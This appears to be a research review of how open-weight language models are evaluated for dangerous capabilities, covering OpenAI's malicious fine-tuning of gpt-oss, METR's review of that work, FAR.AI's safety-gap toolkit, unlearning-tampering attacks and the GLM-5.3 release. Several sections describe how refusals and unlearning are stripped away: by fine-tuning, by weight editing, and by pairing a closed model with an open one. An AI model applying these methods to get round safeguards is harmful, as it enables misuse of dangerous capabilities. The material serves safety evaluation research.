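In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 3 points, gaining 15 points takes 32 times as many tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that tests with a fixed budget can understate newer models' abilities more than older ones', and recommends reporting results across a range of budgets. Extra computing doesn't always help. On a set of health questions, every model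 AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget.

### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

The strongest objection to this is that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the long initial stage in which it learns from trillions of words. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states that no later training can bring out an ability the model did not acquire in pretraining. If so, an evaluator could thoroughly test one base model (the model as it stands after pretraining), and the result would show the upper limit of what any altered version could do.

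*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides good evidence for part of this. It examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before a short period of reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, so the training had mainly made occasional successes reliable.

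Li and Liu show how this works when training has to keep the model close to the original:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

A smaller β lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 22,000, raising its probability to 69%. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, as the objection says.

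But an evaluator would struggle to use this ceiling. In 64 attempts, the original model has a 0.6% chance of producing that correct answer at least once. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts and some way to recognise the correct answer among them. Recognising it is easy for school maths, which has an answer key, and much harder for a new laboratory procedure.

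The base model can also be capable of every step in a task but unable to complete the whole. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring how often a model produces whole solutions and, separately, whether it can do each step. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task less than once in a thousand attempts. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every step sometimes learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a full solution to reward. They improved a great deal after a modest number of worked examples. The experiments used three small models on artificial tasks, but it seems sensible for evaluators to test the steps as well as the whole task.

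Other results suggest that later training can do more than amplify abilities a model already has. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. The models improved both with one attempt and with 32, which the researchers interpret as an expansion of what the models could solve. Models that scored higher before reinforcement learning generally scored higher afterwards, so tests of a base model can help predict later performance even when they don't show its upper limit.

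The objection fails when an alteration adds information. A fact discovered after pretraining can't be in the weights, but a user can train the model on it or put it in a prompt. A well-funded group can also continue pretraining on a large body of specialist text. *Continually self-improving AI* includes distillation from stronger models among the methods that pretraining limits. But Li and Liu argue that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced by itself, which seems more plausible when the stronger model knows things the weaker one doesn't.

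A thorough test of the base model is a good guide to what people can do with cheap fine-tuning and public data, but a poor guide to what someone could do with private data, much better tools or a far larger budget. Tse and colleagues call some of these people "well-resourced actors", who have their own data and as much computing power as a developer.

### What spread across countries adds

People in many countries adapt open-weight models, but most safety tests cover only a few languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers machine-translated 75 harmful requests from English into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests, but it gave 35 to the 375 translated ones. An automated classifier judged the answers, so the exact rate is uncertain.

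This matters most for ordinary users who run the model as released, because a determined attacker can remove the refusals in any language. For capability, the bigger problem is that a model may do badly in a language when the evaluator tests it, then improve after local developers train it on text the evaluator never had.

National institutes have started to test models together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint exercise by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The main purpose of the exercise was to develop a common testing method. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises by the international network of institutes, the latest from July 2025. Three exercises can't cover all the languages and uses of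 a model that people download worldwide.

Local data and uses are even harder for outside testers to cover. A hospital may train a model on patient records that it can't legally send abroad, or a bank may connect one to a payment system used in a single country. Laws also differ on what counts as harmful and what researchers may test. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified in several stages across different jurisdictions.

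A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own altered version of a model often has no duty to tell the original developer, who may be in another country. Researchers do publish what they find and users can contact developers, so Toh and Jain's diagram of an open release is a little too strong in showing "no feedback path" from altered versions to the developer. But a developer can't count on hearing about a problem.

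### Not tested, not testable, or not reported

When there is no public evidence that a derivative is dangerous, there are at least three possible explanations besides its being safe.

Evaluators may miss an ability because they didn't test for it, although they could have. This is usually the case for abilities that a model has but refuses to use, and for many that need only a little training. More money, time and access to the weights would help evaluators find these abilities.

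Developers can't test for other abilities before release, even with a bigger budget, because those abilities depend on secret data, on models that don't exist yet or on future techniques. Developers can only allow a safety margin for these abilities, restrict access or accept the risk.

Someone may also have found the ability and not reported it. Open weights make such abilities easier to find, because thousands of outsiders can try alterations and methods that a central evaluator wouldn't think of, and many will publish their results. But criminals won't, and a company may stay silent to protect its business. A well-meaning researcher may also hesitate, because a detailed report could show others how to reproduce the ability.

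A score alone doesn't help readers distinguish these cases. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that unless testers describe how they elicited a model's capabilities, a claim about those capabilities is only a claim about a test configuration. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. If a developer said that it had found no dangerous hacking ability after ten fine-tuning runs on public data, readers would know that longer training and private data remained untested.

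## What happened when researchers altered models to find the worst case?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, after testing how dangerous it could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train a model for harmful tasks and then measure how capable it has become. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests.

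The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They assumed that this attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. That assumption probably depends more on the attacker lacking expertise than on lacking money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run took 2.1 million processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, although a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments.

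Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" capability threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice probably couldn't have assembled the training data for this study, but could download an altered version of the model that a skilled team had posted.

Zhang argues that evaluations often leave such assumptions about attackers unstated. He proposes specifying an attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The OpenAI study is fairly explicit about skill and money but sets no time limit.

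The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science benchmark. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

### The biology version

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and to answer public and internal biology questions. Early tests had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they trained it on that too.

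The researchers used four main tests. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in writing. The free-response test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model has to identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure, and in TroubleshootingBench it does the same for 52 procedures that are not available online.

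The scores (in per cent) are from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Papernotes' online summary of the study. The expert figures are from the study itself, except the one for TroubleshootingBench, which is from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | Released model | Refusals removed | Full biology training | OpenAI o3 | Best open-weight rival | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
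| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 80 |
| Free response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

(OpenAI calculated the expert figures in different ways. For TroubleshootingBench, for example, it used the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs.)

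Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On the free-response test, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, and removing its refusals was enough to raise the score to 62.5%. The model rarely refused on the other three tests, where all the extra training together added only 1.7 to 7.7 points. On the tacit knowledge test, nearly all of the gain came from web search. The version with search but without the extra biology data scored 75.4%.

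OpenAI's closed model o3, also with its refusals removed and web search available, scored higher on all four tests in this table. But the study's text puts the altered gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while Zhang also reports it as 1.2 points behind. Either difference is small compared with the margins of error on some tests, which were several points wide.

The open-weight models compared with the altered gpt-oss were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four. It led most clearly on TroubleshootingBench, where even the released version beat the others. On free response, the differences were within the margin of error.

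The comparison was unequal because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rivals or give them web search. To estimate what search might add, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. They acknowledge that they underestimated what the rivals could do in the worst case. This probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over existing open models than it was, so a fairer comparison would probably strengthen OpenAI's case for release. But the unequal testing also means the study can't show how dangerous someone could make DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models.

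SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. However, the model card describes it as below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

More training didn't always raise scores. On SecureBio's virology test, Papernotes lists 42.2% for the version with only its refusals removed and 36.4% for the one with full biology training. The test had only 101 questions, so the difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to score every altered version instead of only the most heavily trained one. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't raise its tacit knowledge score either.

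The researchers also looked for effects of the original training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from adding such data back. They didn't test this, and they list further pretraining among the things that might have produced a more capable model.

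### The hacking version

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which players break into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, where it had to combine several steps into one attack.

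The training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and was still 3 points below o3's. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the five networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Web search was also of little use, since the model didn't try to search in 74% of cases and searching helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general tasks of this kind, so a little more training on hacking didn't fix these problems.

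The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted a curve to their results:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. The attempts are fully independent if α is 1, but the model tends to repeat its mistakes if α is lower. If p is 5%, a 75% chance of success takes 28 attempts with α at 1 and about 730 with α at 0.5.

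The researchers estimated that reaching a 75% success rate on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. Someone could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but would risk being noticed long before then when attacking a live network.

### The decision to release

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach the High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in biology or hacking. The researchers thought the release would add at most a little biological capability to what was already available. OpenAI published the weights, and the researchers say their results contributed to that decision.

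The case that the altered gpt-oss stayed below High relies heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that threshold. The altered model generally scored lower than o3. This is reasonable evidence about capability, but most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and the study didn't measure how much the model would help an actual novice. A similar score also doesn't mean a similar risk, because OpenAI can monitor people who use o3.

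Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was testing, after SecureBio had finished comparing the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI found that the new models were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had made its decision before those releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance over other open models.

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying too much on such comparisons. If ten successive releases each add two points to the best open-weight score, none of them looks important, but together they add 20 points. The researchers therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

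### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published an account of its part in October 2025.

OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that would improve the tests or the elicitation, matter for catastrophic risk, and take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR saw an early draft of the study with results for o4-mini, details of the training data and transcripts of tests. It didn't assess gpt-oss as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, but says it didn't change its conclusions.

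METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR's table shows eight recommendations adopted, though METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11.

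Several of METR's urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. When METR reviewed the method, ProtocolQA was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a model's classification could depend heavily on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added the training on faulty laboratory procedures and reported more clearly whether the model had failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

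OpenAI rejected three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to let the model make several attempts on every test and choose the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, which OpenAI thought would leave a major gap.

The third was to estimate what someone could do by combining models, using a closed model for most of the work and an open one wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the exercise wouldn't reveal much. That is a fair point about those questions, but it also means they can't measure one of the main ways an open model might help an attacker, which is by filling in the steps a closed model refuses.

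METR had also asked for clear criteria for the High threshold, and was still concerned about this after the release. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to High.

The threat model also left out further development by other people. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that improved model, so the budget OpenAI assumed for the attacker would cover only the last part of the work. OpenAI hadn't asked METR to consider this case.

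### How much refusal training hides

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, ask a narrower question: how much of a model's dangerous capability do its safeguards hide? The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, published software that removes a model's safeguards and compares it before and after. They use a simple measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

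The safety gap is this figure after removing the safeguards minus the figure before.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by another AI model. The researchers did not write answers to these requests because publishing them could help attackers.

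Take an invented model that answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly. With its safeguards it complies with 10% of harmful requests, and without them it complies with 90%:

before: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

after: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

The safety gap is 0.56. The model learned nothing new from the alteration, but someone looking for dangerous advice would get far more from the altered version.

The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their methods for removing safeguards included fine-tuning the models on just 51 examples of compliance with harmful requests and editing the weights directly. Most of the Llama models had complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests about biology, but without safeguards they complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the Llama models' accuracy, which ranged from about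 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest.

The safety gap therefore widened as models got larger. Actual compliance rates varied, but if removing the safeguards had raised compliance from 5% to 95% at every size, the gap would have been 0.90 times the model's accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.77 for the largest. With the safeguards in place, effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for most models. An evaluator who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 405 billion.

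The formula may understate this growth because it doesn't correct for guessing. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random gets 25% right. Correcting for this with (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75 gives 0.40 for the smallest Llama and 0.80 for the largest. By this measure, the gap would double instead of growing by about half.

The formula can also overstate the danger. It assumes that a model answers harmful requests as accurately as harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning made answers to simple trivia questions 10–30 percentage points worse, according to an AI judge, though larger models were less affected. The multiple-choice tests didn't detect this. Direct editing barely affected answer quality, so an attacker might prefer it.

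These experiments removed refusals but didn't try to teach the models anything dangerous, so they don't estimate the full worst case. They also covered only two model families, both from 2024 and with fairly weak safeguards. The researchers removed safeguards from the largest Llama using separate software and a compressed copy of the model, and couldn't apply direct editing to it.

### Can tampering tests predict other attacks?

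Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with "unlearning", further training meant to make it forget. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well unlearning works and whether tampering with models can help evaluators anticipate attacks they haven't tried.

The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, saving eight versions from each method at different stages of training. One more version from earlier research brought the total to 65 models. The researchers attacked each model with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or the model's internal activity. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing would get about 25.

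| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

After Representation Rerouting, for example, the model seemed to have lost almost all of the targeted knowledge, and the best prompt attack recovered only two points. Tampering restored nearly all of it. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Tamper Attack Resistance was harder to undo, but in this experiment the resulting model's writing was often not fluent.

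The researchers then used the prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Models that were more vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, and fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack. An evaluator could therefore use a fine-tuning test as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. That estimate can still be too low, as with the original Llama model, where the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack scored 71%.

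They also used principal component analysis, which summarises many related measurements with a few underlying patterns, and found that three patterns explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success. This suggests that an evaluator could learn most of what all 11 attacks would reveal by running a few well-chosen ones. The largest pattern separated two kinds of fine-tuning from the other attacks, so a set of prompt attacks alone would be a poor choice. The tampering attacks also took less computing than the best prompt attacks.

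The experiment used the results of tampering to predict the results of prompts, which is useful for closed models because most of their users can only send prompts. For an open-weight model, evaluators would also like to predict the results of more skilful tampering, which the experiment didn't test. The original model already had the knowledge, so the results show how easily someone can recover an ability, but not how easily someone could add one.

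The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

### Newer models

The models in all three studies date from 2024 and 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so the results for gpt-oss are weak evidence about what a newer model such as GLM-5.2 could do after malicious fine-tuning.

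The hacking results are probably the most outdated. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks unaided; gpt-oss failed mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general. Kimi K3 has since completed a different simulated network, The Last Ones, once. Only a test would show whether a model that is better at long tasks would gain more or less from training on hacking. It might gain more because fewer other weaknesses would hold it back, or less if its ordinary training already covers most of what it needs.

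The comparison OpenAI used is also becoming less helpful. It works only while a developer's own model is weaker than a closed model that falls below the danger threshold. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer whose model is better than o3 needs another way to show that altered versions are safe enough.

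Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release. They also want developers to consider other ways of altering a model, including pruning, merging and distillation, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

Covering all of these would be expensive, especially for the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. On a machine with eight high-end processors, the FAR.AI software can remove safeguards from models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than nine times that size. Outside researchers can test smaller models this way fairly cheaply, but few organisations besides the developers have the hardware and expertise to repeat what OpenAI did on the largest ones.

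## What do developers test before publishing weights?

Few developers have reported anything like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss. The broadest evidence comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most of these practices were designed for closed models and leave out risks specific to open weights. To address those risks, they propose four approaches, which they call "proportional evaluation". Only one of the 37 families was evaluated using all four, and most were evaluated using none.

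A model family could miss the full set because one approach was very demanding. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the families that met none, which were most of the 37, or at least 19. But this count treats small research models and leading models equally. Tse and colleagues think that models well below the best closed ones need only simplified evaluation, so some of these developers may have had little reason to do more.

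### What developers write down

A smaller but more detailed survey by Casper and colleagues covered the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of October 15, 2025, among those that had released a general-purpose language model that year. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model. Where several sizes of a model shared one report, they counted the family once. They also read the reports for six image and video generators that earlier studies had linked to deepfakes.

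The researchers looked for five kinds of safety measure that still matter after someone downloads the weights. For each one, they recorded whether the developer wrote nothing about it, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper.

| Measure | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curating training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
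| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing tampered versions | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 | 0 |

The only language model with tampering tests was gpt-oss. The six mentions of data curation cover very different amounts of work. IBM gave it a dedicated section in the documentation for Granite 3.3, while Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences each for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Some of the longer descriptions were about safety training at later stages, not about removing dangerous material before the main training, which is the kind of curation that might make a model harder to misuse after release.

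Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have used techniques they didn't mention. The paper also doesn't judge the quality of the measures that developers did describe. It suggests three possible reasons for the gaps: developers aren't using these techniques, they are using them without saying so, or the techniques don't work well enough yet. A developer might reasonably keep a test private, since a detailed account of how to make a model dangerous could help an attacker.

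The survey also leaves out separate models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published as safety filters for a main model's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues excluded these because anyone running the weights can switch them off. The filters still help businesses prevent accidents, but they aren't evidence of what the main model can do without them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes, as the two reviews do, that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning and that developers rarely do this. It cites both reviews, though, so it adds little independent evidence. The reviews aren't fully independent of each other either, because Stephen Casper co-wrote both.

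Better documentation would at least distinguish models that weren't tested from models whose tests weren't reported. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a checklist for this. One box records whether the developer's tests have confirmed that fine-tuning can get around the model's safeguards. Others record whether the developer repeated its safety tests after distillation and compared the results with the base model's. For some attacks, the developer would have to choose "resistant", "vulnerable" or "not tested". The last option is the most useful here because it keeps readers from assuming that a test took place.

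### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-4.5, released in 2025, was one of four language models, out of ten in the survey, whose documentation mentioned none of the five measures. The company handled GLM-5.3 quite differently a year later.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. The company said the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and that it wanted to harden the model first, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report. Z.ai missed its announced date for the weights and published them on August 28.

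Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened it to more users and offered it through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.) In these trials, the model found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 major software projects, including more than 1,000 of medium or high risk.

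Z.ai was fairly open about the results. In the model card, the company wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. KIberblick reproduces the company's scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

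The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of test. If Z.ai had measured only how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws, it would have seen a gain of about seven points. But the model's score more than doubled on one test of exploiting flaws and more than tripled on the other. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them. Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of hacking ability.

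These scores are for the model as Z.ai built it, so they are a lower bound on what altered versions can do. The same is true of the trials with security partners, unless some partners could change the weights.

Z.ai said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, according to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026). That is about ten working days, on top of any testing done before the announcement. OpenAI had asked METR for improvements to its gpt-oss tests that would take up to 14 working days, so some of those wouldn't have fit into Z.ai's extra time.

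Z.ai's Li Zixuan said that the licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only if an organisation has annual revenue above $10 billion and wants to offer the model to others as a service. Everyone else can run the model, fine-tune it and sell products based on it without a review. The hardware requirements probably keep out more people than the licence does, since KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes.

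Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as a good example of choosing the right channel, but three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so this isn't an outside judgment. The framework also sets a higher standard than the release is known to have met. It recommends adversarial fine-tuning, as well as new tests whenever a developer changes how it releases a model, which would include moving from an API to downloadable weights. Its description of the release mentions safety evaluations but no adversarial fine-tuning. Casper's caveat applies here too, because Z.ai may have done such tests without reporting them.

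Holding back the weights was still useful because, for two weeks, Z.ai could have cancelled their publication if a partner had found something alarming. A company that publishes the weights on the day it announces a model doesn't have that option.

### How other developers compare

Toh and Jain divide the industry by companies' public positions. Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping their most advanced models closed, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open weights. In practice, some companies publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) compared developers in November 2025. Google and xAI protected the weights of their leading models, but Google published those of its less capable Gemma family and xAI published those of Grok 1, an older model. Meta had published the weights of Llama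 4 Maverick, which the institute counted as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time.

Publishing only weaker models is itself a safety measure, because it limits what anyone can do with the weights even if the developer never tests an altered version. But it works only while the weaker models aren't dangerous, and each year's best models are considered weak a year later. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the Google, Meta or xAI releases, so a company's position on openness had no visible effect on whether it included them.

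The table below combines these practices with the results of Casper and colleagues' survey. The right-hand column covers only the five measures they looked for.

| Developer | Weights | Reported for its 2025 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Publishes Qwen models | 1–3 sentences on data curation (Qwen3) |
| DeepSeek | Publishes its R1 model | None of the five (R1) |
| Google | Publishes Gemma, keeps leading models closed | 1–3 sentences on data curation (Gemma 3) |
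| Nvidia | Favours open weights | A paragraph on data curation (Nemotron-Nano) |
| OpenAI | Publishes gpt-oss, keeps leading models closed | A paragraph on data curation and a paper on malicious fine-tuning (gpt-oss) |

OpenAI describes safety as "foundational to our approach to open models", and it published its safety tests, including the results of its attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous.

DeepSeek looks worst in the table, which is a little unfair because it put R1 through peer review and published an article about the model in *Nature* in September 2025. Tse and colleagues give peer review as an example of good practice. They also cite the article when they warn that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around a model's safeguards, and that fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. Peer reviewers can check whether a developer's claims follow from its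 evidence, but the weights may already have been public for months by then, as R1's were.

Meta and Moonshot AI weren't in the survey. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's current safety framework as an acknowledgment that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. That is a reason to test more before release. Like Z.ai, Moonshot gave users access to its model before publishing the weights. It launched Kimi K3 11 days before its deadline for publishing them. Such a gap gives a developer time to test, but it isn't evidence of testing, because the developer might also want to sell access before anyone else can host the model.

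Developers also need to test altered versions of closed models that customers can fine-tune. OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some of their closed models through an API. Toh and Jain cite research in which a team used this kind of service to remove a closed model's safety training. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the company keeps control of the altered version.

### Why developers test so little

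The burden on developers is one reason. The *Science Policy Forum Paper* from the security company Irregular describes a method for deciding whether a required evaluation is worth that burden, which includes computing, staff effort, and disruption to the developer's systems or release schedule. A worst-case study like OpenAI's involves all of these.

Simpler tests can be very cheap, though. Toh and Jain cite a team that removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing. Doing the same to a much larger model would cost more, but still little compared with developing it. So while cost can explain why few developers train a model on biology or hacking as OpenAI did, it can't explain why a large company would skip removing the refusals and running its usual tests again.

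Developers may skip testing a version of the model without refusals because they already expect someone to remove them. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that practical defences can only make the process more burdensome. But developers who run the test would still learn what the model can do without refusals, which is more important than learning whether the refusals can be removed.

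Developers also lack a standard test of how well safeguards resist attack. Researchers measure an attack by the number of training steps, tokens or processor-hours, or by the effort it takes, and a model that resists one attack can fail against another. If one developer reports that its safeguards survived 500 steps of fine-tuning and another reports that its safeguards survived two hours, nobody can tell from those results which model is safer. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

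Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Without such a threshold, a developer that finds fine-tuning raises a model's hacking score from 40 to 55 has no agreed way to decide whether to stop the release.

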